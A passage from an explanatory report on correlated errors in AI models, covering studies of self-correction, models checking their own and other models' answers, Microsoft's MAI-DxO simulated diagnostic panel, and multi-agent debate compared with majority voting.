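People who consult the models could also adopt their errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but no more than expected from people learning the truth as events unfolded. The models may still have had some influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, and less experienced people might rely on a model more.

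Financial regulators and insurers have begun to treat shared AI errors as a risk. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (2025), the European Union's financial-stability body, say that widespread use of similar models could worsen a crisis, because banks might build up the same exposures and react to the market in the same way. They rank this risk below the difficulty of monitoring AI systems and the small number of companies that supply them.

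In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which announced it, warns that failures could spread across entire industries. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report distinguishes concentration risk, where many companies depend on one supplier and a single breakdown stops them all, from correlation risk, where separate systems keep running but make similar bad decisions. Both would affect an insurer, because it relies on its customers not all making claims at the same time.

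The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, and does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. It recommends that companies map the models, data sources and suppliers their systems depend on. This should reveal most concentration risk, but it can miss correlation risk, because models from companies with no known connection can make nearly identical mistakes, as Google's and Writer's did. To find such shared mistakes, a company would have to run its models on past cases with known outcomes and count how often they were wrong on the same case.

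## One model checking its own answers

A user may ask a model to check its own answer because a second company's model costs extra and may make the same mistakes. Researchers call this self-correction when the model revises its answer without new outside evidence. The check is useful if the model corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

### The 2023 result and what has changed

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) claim that models cannot correct their own answers to reasoning problems. They had each model answer a question, review its answer for mistakes, and then answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on the arithmetic, but on multiple-choice commonsense questions it fell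 from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider can push it towards one of them.

Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests, but in their experiments the model stopped revising once its answer matched the answer key, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, and starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, random guessing among the untried options with the same stopping rule would have reached about 88% after two more guesses.

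Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task with fixed requirements, the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues moved the explanation into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 instead of 53.0, and the review then lowered the score to 75.1.

Some of the losses they measured are small. They tested most models on 200 questions per set, so GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 91.5% to 90.0% on the arithmetic amounts to three questions. Still, no model scored higher after two rounds than it had at the start. Kamoi and colleagues' survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) drew the less sweeping conclusion that models can correct themselves if they get reliable outside feedback, or if developers train them for it on a large scale.

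Many newer models check their work before they give a first answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a user asks one of the newer models to check its answer, the model has therefore often checked it once already.

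Self-correction also works better on some tasks than on others. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested it with five models on several kinds of problem. It helped most on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that a long formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by putting the values into the formula. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. The second pass turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

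The results were much weaker on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that offers no comparable way to check an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first and 13.5% after revision. It replaced about three-quarters of its right answers with wrong ones and corrected about an eighth of its wrong answers, which looks more like guessing again than checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 9.3%.

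Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with other uses of the same computing time, such as generating several answers and taking a vote. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra work on the problem rather than from checking. But the title of the 2023 paper is no longer true as a general statement, because a current model can correct its own reasoning when checking an answer is a different and easier task than finding it.

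### Counting repairs and losses

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a simple way to account for both effects. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

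Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and revision repairs 35% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, revision repairs an average of 17.5 of the 50 wrong ones but spoils 19 of the 950 right ones. Accuracy falls by 0.15 percentage points, even though the model is far more likely to fix a given wrong answer than to spoil a given right one. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would gain 12.8 points. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of 94.6%, which is the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

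For self-checking to help, a model that is already accurate must therefore change very few of its correct answers. With an initial accuracy of 99% and a recovery rate of 35%, accuracy improves only if the harm rate is below about 0.35%.

Zhang applied this accounting to 29 open models and three tests: yes-or-no questions about a passage, the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and questions about whether a set of correlations implies a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causation. The published counts for five of the pairings give these figures:

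| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, arithmetic | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 |

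The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate of the larger one, but its accuracy still rose a great deal because it had few right answers to begin with. However, its initial score of 17.4% is far below what Llama-3.1-8B usually scores on GSM8K, probably because of the first prompt or the way answers were extracted. If so, the large gain came mostly from correcting a poor start, like the one in the 2023 writing task.

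OLMo-3-7B got 786 of the 1,319 arithmetic problems wrong, and revision corrected none of them. The procedure asked the model to keep or change each answer, and the original answer stood in practically every case, either by the model's decision or by default.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave eleven models five different instructions for revising the same answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. The more forcefully an instruction urged the model to switch, the more changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right.

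Revision corrects some answers and spoils others, so an obvious improvement is to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small statistical programs to pick these answers using signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised everything, and 86.0% when it revised selectively. But on the causation questions, where revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, the program blocked the revisions and the gain was lost. Zhang calls the results for selective revision exploratory because the surviving records do not show for every model that the program was tested on fresh questions.

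### An error under somebody else's name

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by presenting the same mistake in two ways. The text a chatbot works from labels each passage as the user's or the model's. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies that it is 2. In the other, Tsui inserts the statement that the answer is 3 into the model's own turn, as though the model had just written it, and lets the model continue. The model ends its turn without correcting the mistake.

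Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The mistakes ranged from trivial slips like this one to wrong steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui's measure, the blind spot, is the share of a model's corrections that disappears when the mistake carries its own label:

blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is the model's) / (success when the error is the user's)

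If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that could be tested this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. So the models could usually correct the mistake but had failed to start. Tsui traces this failure to the examples from which chatbots learn to answer questions. People who write these examples seldom leave a mistake in and then correct it. In five common collections, the typical answer contained no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples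 of corrected mistakes reduced the blind spot by 76%.

These were planted mistakes, however, and a model that can add 1 and 1 would be unlikely to write 3 by itself. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing errors to the user therefore helps models correct only a minority of their real errors, and they may lack the knowledge to correct the rest. Every case in the benchmark also contains an error, so its scores don't measure how many right answers "Wait" would lead models to change. Zhang's results for forceful instructions suggest that this could be a real problem.

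### Checking answers about medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of models that approve their own mistakes. It used medical images because the answer often depends on one visible detail, such as which lung is affected or how many lesions there are. Six open models answered questions from five collections. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation, and judged whether the answer was correct.

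The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones. Averaged over the combinations, their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, about as often as random guesses would be.

A lenient checker would accept many wrong answers from any model, so Jin and colleagues also tested whether the models were more lenient with their own. Each of the six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced them. The researchers then adjusted statistically for how readily each checker approves answers and how convincing each model's errors are. For all six, the odds of acceptance were still higher when the checker had made the error itself, by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53. A checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept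 between 78% and 93% of its own.

One possible explanation is that the checkers made little use of the image. To test this, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one from the same collection. About a third of the approvals changed, so the image had some influence. But similar shares of the false and correct acceptances remained after the swap (66.4% and 70.4%), so the checkers' use of the image did little to separate right answers from wrong.

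Alternatively, seeing the proposed answer may have biased the checker. If so, the model should do better when it solves the question with that answer hidden. Jin and colleagues tested this on questions the model had answered incorrectly, and in 79.0% of cases the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it. Starting a new conversation can stop a model from copying a doctor's diagnosis, but here it did much less to stop the model from repeating its own mistake.

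A narrower test did help. For example, if the first answer places a shadow in the left lung and a fresh attempt places it in the right, the model turns this disagreement into a neutral instruction, such as to report which side the shadow appears on. It then examines the image in a new conversation that contains the instruction but neither answer. The researchers finalize this observation before comparing it with the two answers. The fresh attempt serves only to show what to check, and does not count as a vote against the first answer.

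In a trial of this idea, the test overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances (2,809 answers) and 12.1% of the correct ones (1,064). These figures imply that about 57% of the answers the checkers originally approved were wrong, as were about 54% of those still approved after the test. The test overturned wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, but the answers that passed it were still unreliable. It also depends on contrasting the first answer with a second, fresh attempt, so it helps little when that attempt repeats the original error. Jin and colleagues developed the idea into a procedure called MirageCheck, which accepted fewer wrong answers than the best alternative they tried among methods that hide the proposed answer from the checker.

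False acceptances do more damage when a system uses the verdict as feedback. Jin and colleagues let the models answer, check and revise for five rounds. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the checker had accepted them. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected.

The six models are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and medical images are difficult for them. In one comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones. The 71% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a leading model of late 2026 would approve its own mistakes.

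More capable models are better at spotting errors in general. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for olympiad problems. Twenty-nine models then graded the same steps, and the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 recognised about 98% of the correct steps but only 14% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 recognised about 94% of the correct steps and 79% of the incorrect ones, so it still accepted roughly one incorrect step in five, and a single incorrect step invalidates a proof.

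### Checking by another family of models

If a model favours its own errors, a different model should be a better checker. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, commonsense and expert knowledge. They grouped the models into families, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, and compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families.

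Their measure is called verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a checker approves 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker approves 54 right and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If the checker also approves 90% of the wrong answers, it approves 54 right and 36 wrong ones. Then 60% of the approved answers are right, so there is no gain, even though the checker judged 58 of the 100 answers correctly.

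The gain predicts what would happen if the model kept producing new answers until the checker approved one. Lu and colleagues confirmed this with 144 pairs of models. The prediction became more accurate as they allowed more attempts, up to ten.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a check by another model in the same family, and most from a check by a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Better solvers were therefore more useful for checking other families' answers but not their own. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where a checker can often test an answer directly, as in Stav and colleagues' SAT puzzles.

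Part of the difference between self-checking and outside checking probably reflects ability. A strong model's mistakes are mostly on hard problems, while other families' models also make easy mistakes that a strong checker can spot. Lu and colleagues also found that the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but accurate models tend to give similar answers anyway, so the effects of similarity and ability are hard to separate.

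An October 2026 experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) shows the same difficulty. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one such review and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. The errors found by Claude and the outside model overlapped less than those found by two Claude reviews, so the outside model caught errors that another run of Claude would probably have missed.

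However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing in a new session. Song also found almost no difference between reviews in a new session and reviews in the session that produced the text. This seems to conflict with the large effect Tsui found from relabelling an error, although the tasks were very different. Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain, and the remaining same-model records contain no raw output.

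The errors in Song's texts were planted, so the experiment does not test whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it is prone to make. Jin and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on that point, because all the errors were the models' own and the analysis allowed for differences between checkers. Anyone choosing a checker still has to weigh its independence against its ability, as with the error-prone inspector described earlier.

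### Training a model to check

Self-checking might be weak because developers have mostly rewarded models for solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of several small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded one version for solving problems and the other for correctly judging its own solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch it judged. Both versions then judged solutions that another model had written.

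| Model size (parameters) | Correct judgements before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to check answers made all three models better judges. Training to solve problems had no effect on the smallest model's judging, made the middle one's worse, and helped the largest almost as much as training to check. Three models are too few to show whether the advantage of training to check would disappear at larger sizes.

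The models that had learned only to check also became about as good at solving problems as those that had practised solving. The largest one solved 38.4% of the test problems, while the same-sized model that had practised solving got 38.9%, and it used about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter output to better judgement about when a solution needs checking. They mention earlier analyses in which much of the checking that reasoning models write out had little effect on the final answer, so phrases like "let me check" are weak evidence that a model has checked anything.

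This training depends on an answer key, which supplies outside information that the model lacks when it later checks itself. An answer key is easy to provide for mathematics but would be much harder to provide for flood estimates. Chen and colleagues also discarded every problem the model got wrong on all its attempts, since such problems are usually too hard for it to learn much from. This is reasonable for training, but it leaves out the mistakes a model makes every time.

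### Errors that vary and errors that recur

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. One makes random slips on a tenth of its attempts, whatever the question. The other always fails on the same tenth of the questions. They would score about the same on a test that asks each question once. If each model answers three times and the majority wins, the first is right on 97.2% of questions, while the second stays at 90%. A user who doesn't know the right answer can also notice the first model's slips because its answers differ between attempts, but the second model gives the same answer every time.

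In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent current models are on 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. A model counted as consistent only if it was right repeatedly and on all the variants.

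The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they succeeded at least once on every family. But they were consistent on only 85.8% of families on average, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 92.4%. Some cheaper models were far less consistent. The lowest of twelve representative models was consistent on only 18.6% of families, although it could solve nearly all of them on some tries.

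On these questions, then, the best models' remaining errors mostly varied from one attempt to the next. Asking again, or in slightly different words, has a good chance of producing a different answer, which warns the user but doesn't show which answer is right. If a model counts the mugs correctly on only one try in four, a majority vote will usually pick a wrong number or produce no winner, so the user has to look at the picture.

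More reasoning is a less dependable remedy. A model that has misread an image can reason at length from the wrong facts. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results much less on these questions than on those about text and symbols.

The exam covers only tasks that people find easy, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed at least once in four tries. Its results therefore don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use or what happens on hard professional questions. Results can be very different, as they were with Jin and colleagues' medical images, although the models tested there were much weaker. If a clinic had asked those models to answer each question twice and had investigated every disagreement, it would have caught only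 about a fifth of the errors, because in the other cases the second answer repeated the first or was consistent with it.

Before a water authority relies on a flood estimate, it could have the model calculate the figure ten times in separate conversations, reordering the records or rewording the request each time. If one run misplaces a decimal point or skips a year of rainfall, its result will stand out from the other nine. But if every run used the same unsuitable flood formula, comparing the results would not reveal the error.

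## Panels and debates staged within one model

A user can tell a model to play several specialists and have them argue, instead of asking it the same question ten times. A water authority could ask a model to answer first as a hydrologist, then as a geologist, and then as an engineer who looks for faults in the first two answers. This costs far less than hiring three people, but it has the main advantage of a real team only if the roles make different mistakes despite being played by the same model.

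### Microsoft's simulated physicians

A prominent system of this kind is Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how it has a single language model play five doctors:

| Role | Duty |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding |
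| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the names of tests are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

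In each round, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Its five members divide up the work by steps of making a diagnosis, not by specialties such as cardiology or neurology, and each relies on the same model's knowledge of every field of medicine.

Nori and colleagues tested the panel on 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only when asked. If the file lacks the result of a requested test, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

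In one case, the opening summary described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue in her abdomen and chest. Three rounds of questions from the panel revealed that she had been very thirsty for two months, that doctors had just diagnosed her with central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder, and that scans showed thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

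Dr. Hypothesis then ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, first. Erdheim-Chester disease, in which certain white blood cells build up in the tissues, came second, and lymphoma third. Dr. Challenger said that signs of disease in the bones would favour Erdheim-Chester, but agreed to a blood test for IgG4 first because it was quicker and cheaper. The result was normal, and Erdheim-Chester moved to the top of the list. The panel ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a particular mutation, and all three supported Erdheim-Chester. The program then prompted the panel to say whether it was sure, and the panel repeated the diagnosis, which was correct.

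The blood test changed the ranking in this case, not Dr. Challenger's objection, although the objection did identify the evidence that the panel looked for in the next round. The gatekeeper, which had access to the diagnosis, had invented the blood result, the biopsy findings and the X-rays. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies in various cases and found none that gave the answer away. But invented findings may resemble the textbook more closely than a real patient's would. That would make the cases easier for everyone tested, so it probably raises scores more than it changes the differences between them.

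### The panel and the same model alone

Nori and colleagues also gave the 304 cases to OpenAI's o3 model without the panel:

| Who makes the diagnosis | Correct | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel played by o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel got about ten more cases right than o3 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The 40% saving is much more certain. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across all models was 11 percentage points. Combining several runs of the panel added another 3.6 points, slightly more than a single run had gained over o3 alone. The runs could order different tests, so combining them also provided more evidence.

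Nori and colleagues read cases where the panel and o3 disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

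It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from having five characters, because the panel also had more detailed instructions. On its own, o3 was given a short prompt to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. The panel was also told to rank the possibilities, look for contrary evidence, limit the number of tests and confirm its answer. A single simulated doctor with the same instructions might have done as well, but the study did not test this. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on self-correction, one apparent gain disappeared when they moved the better instructions into the first prompt.

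### The 2026 results against physicians

The 2025 study also tested 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists on the 56 most recent cases, and they were right only 19.9% of the time. The researchers had barred them from using search engines, AI models and other online medical sources, partly because the original cases are online. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that books, colleagues and feedback are core parts of medical practice, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions.

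A later version of the study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and partly met this objection by letting some physicians look things up. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, they could use textbooks and web searches. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) gives the results for the 304 journal cases:

| Who makes the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference materials | about 22% | not given |
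| Physicians with reference materials | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel played by GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

On 325 emergency cases, the panel was right about 80% of the time and the physicians about 47%.

The panel beat the physicians who had reference materials by about 47 points on the journal cases, but GPT-5 without any roles would have beaten them by 43. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) likewise reports that the results depend heavily on the underlying model, and that the panel's gains were limited in the emergency cases. The clearest benefit of the roles was again the lower cost. Reference materials raised the physicians' score by 14 points, about three times what the roles added to GPT-5, although the physicians had far more room to improve.

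The physicians were mostly generalists working alone, but a hospital would normally send cases like these to a specialist or a team, so the study does not compare a simulated panel with a real one. As a rough, indirect comparison, the panel removed about a fifth of GPT-5's errors, whereas pooling five people's diagnoses removed almost half of one person's errors in Barnett and colleagues' data. The cases and scoring differed, but we would expect a difference in this direction if five roles share more errors than five people do.

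All of this took place in a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent assessments.

### Debate among copies

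Participants in multi-agent debate all have the same task, unlike the roles in MAI-DxO, which have different duties. Yilun Du and four colleagues introduced the method in 2023. As Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) describe it in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, several copies of a model answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and may revise their own. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. Du and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on arithmetic, factual questions and writing biographies with debate than with single answers.

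Since the debate ends in a vote, the vote alone might explain the improvement. Choi and colleagues argued in "Debate or Vote" (2025) that it largely does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, set out the mathematics. Each copy holds a number α for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives the right one is

belief in the right answer = α for the right answer / sum of all the α's

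After each round, every copy adds one to its α for an answer for each copy that gave that answer. Choi and colleagues prove that, under this rule, a copy's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round.

A copy's belief can be modeled as an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. To answer, the copy draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. Three copies with such urns give 1.8 right answers on average. Each copy then adds a ball to its urn for each of the three answers. The share of right balls may rise to 69% or fall to 46% in a particular debate, but the average is 7.8 out of 13, which is still 60%.

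A vote among the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time, so voting helps. If the copies debate for one round before voting, the vote is right 64.6% of the time. The debate makes the result very slightly worse because all three urns now contain the same three extra balls, so the copies' answers are no longer independent.

The proof requires copies that are identical, start with the same beliefs and read the same answers. It also assumes that a right answer shifts the other copies' beliefs exactly as much as a wrong one does, and the result depends mostly on this assumption. If arguments for the truth are no more persuasive than arguments for a mistake, discussion cannot be expected to help. The assumption seems plausible for an obscure fact that no copy can look up. It seems much less plausible for the logic puzzles of Stav and colleagues, where a copy that finds a solution can show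 the others that it works.

### Debates and votes of the same size

Three copies of a model that debate for three rounds generate nine answers, so comparing their result with a single answer gives the debate an unfair advantage. Ferreira and colleagues instead compared it with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. They tested 23 open models on 100 questions of each kind.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
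|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer wherever there was room for improvement, but it did no better than the vote on any of the four, and clearly worse on the commonsense questions. It also took 1.6 times as long, and the models had to process 3.4 times as much text because every copy read what the others had written.

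These results support Choi and colleagues' practical conclusion, but not the assumption behind it. Copies changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Some of this net gain could come from copies conforming to a majority that was usually right, and a vote would achieve the same gain. However, debates among copies of one model also overturned 42.9% of initially wrong majorities, which conformity cannot explain.

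Ferreira and colleagues also varied the number of rounds with ten teams made up of different models. A vote on the teams' first answers was right 84.6% of the time. One exchange raised that to 87.2%, and further rounds added nothing. But the debate did not beat a vote among as many answers as it had generated, because adding answers to a vote also removes errors.

A technical fault may have worsened the results of some debates. The transcript grows with every round, and a model can handle only a limited amount of text. For five of the 23 models, the transcript left no room for a final answer, and the scoring counted an empty answer as wrong. In one comparison, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. After Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with more space, the difference fell below 0.1 points.

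*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on six sets of questions and found a less consistent pattern. Debate beat a majority vote by 2.9 points with the smallest model but lost by 7.1 points with the next smallest. With the other two models, the methods were within about a point of each other.

### Changing what the copies hear

Some researchers have tried to improve debates by letting some answers count more than others. Zhu and colleagues ask each copy to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and train the copies to take account of one another's scores. Suppose that in the urn example a right answer adds two balls, because the copy that gave it is more confident, and a wrong answer adds one. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to about 64% in one round.

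This works only if copies are more confident when they are right. Models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained them on questions with known answers. The improvement therefore depends on having those answers, as it did for the models Chen and colleagues trained to check their own work.

Their other change is to generate more first answers than the debate needs and start with the ones that differ most. This makes it more likely that at least one starting answer is right, but it could also turn a correct majority into a minority. If seven of ten first answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the four most varied answers are one right and three wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that more variety helps, but their proof assumes that a debate's chance of success does not fall as the number of distinct answers rises. They report that their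 methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions.

Nguyen and colleagues leave the first answers unchanged but use another model to choose which ones the copies read, picking those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. Average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than with a majority vote, depending on the model. Reading a minority answer can help a model correct its own, but only if some copy has produced the right answer or the discussion leads one to it.

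### Panels of different models

A panel can also use several models instead of copies of one. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, a higher share than teams of copies did. But debate was not more accurate than voting. The researchers compared debates by 80 teams of three different models with votes among nine separate answers from the same three models. The debates were right 88.4% of the time and the votes 89.4%. The difference was nearly the same on a second set of questions. For teams of five agents drawn from four models, debates and votes of equal size did about equally well.

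The strength of a team's members mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models were right 93.7% of the time, teams of three middling models 87.0%, and teams of three weak models 75.6%. After Ferreira and colleagues controlled for strength, drawing a team from more model families brought no further benefit. Similarly, in the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, mixed groups gained more from voting, but no combination beat the best model.

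In 19 combinations of team and task, a mixed team that debated scored at least 10 points higher than its best member. All 19 involved weak or middling models answering questions of general knowledge or common sense. The average gain in these cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote. Combining different models can therefore correct their individual errors, apparently even without debate.

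Ferreira and colleagues used only small models because the leading models already answer nearly all such questions correctly, so debate would have little room to improve their answers. Debate among leading models might go differently on problems they find hard, especially if one of them can prove its answer.

### What a role can change

Ferreira and colleagues also assigned personalities to the copies in a debate, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and accuracy fell. Three nearly identical personalities lowered it by 7.3 points on the commonsense questions and about 4 points on the academic questions and word problems, compared with a debate without personalities. Accuracy fell less in teams with very different personalities. However, making the personalities more different did not make the copies' first answers disagree more often. A new personality changes a model's style, but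 its errors may stay much the same.

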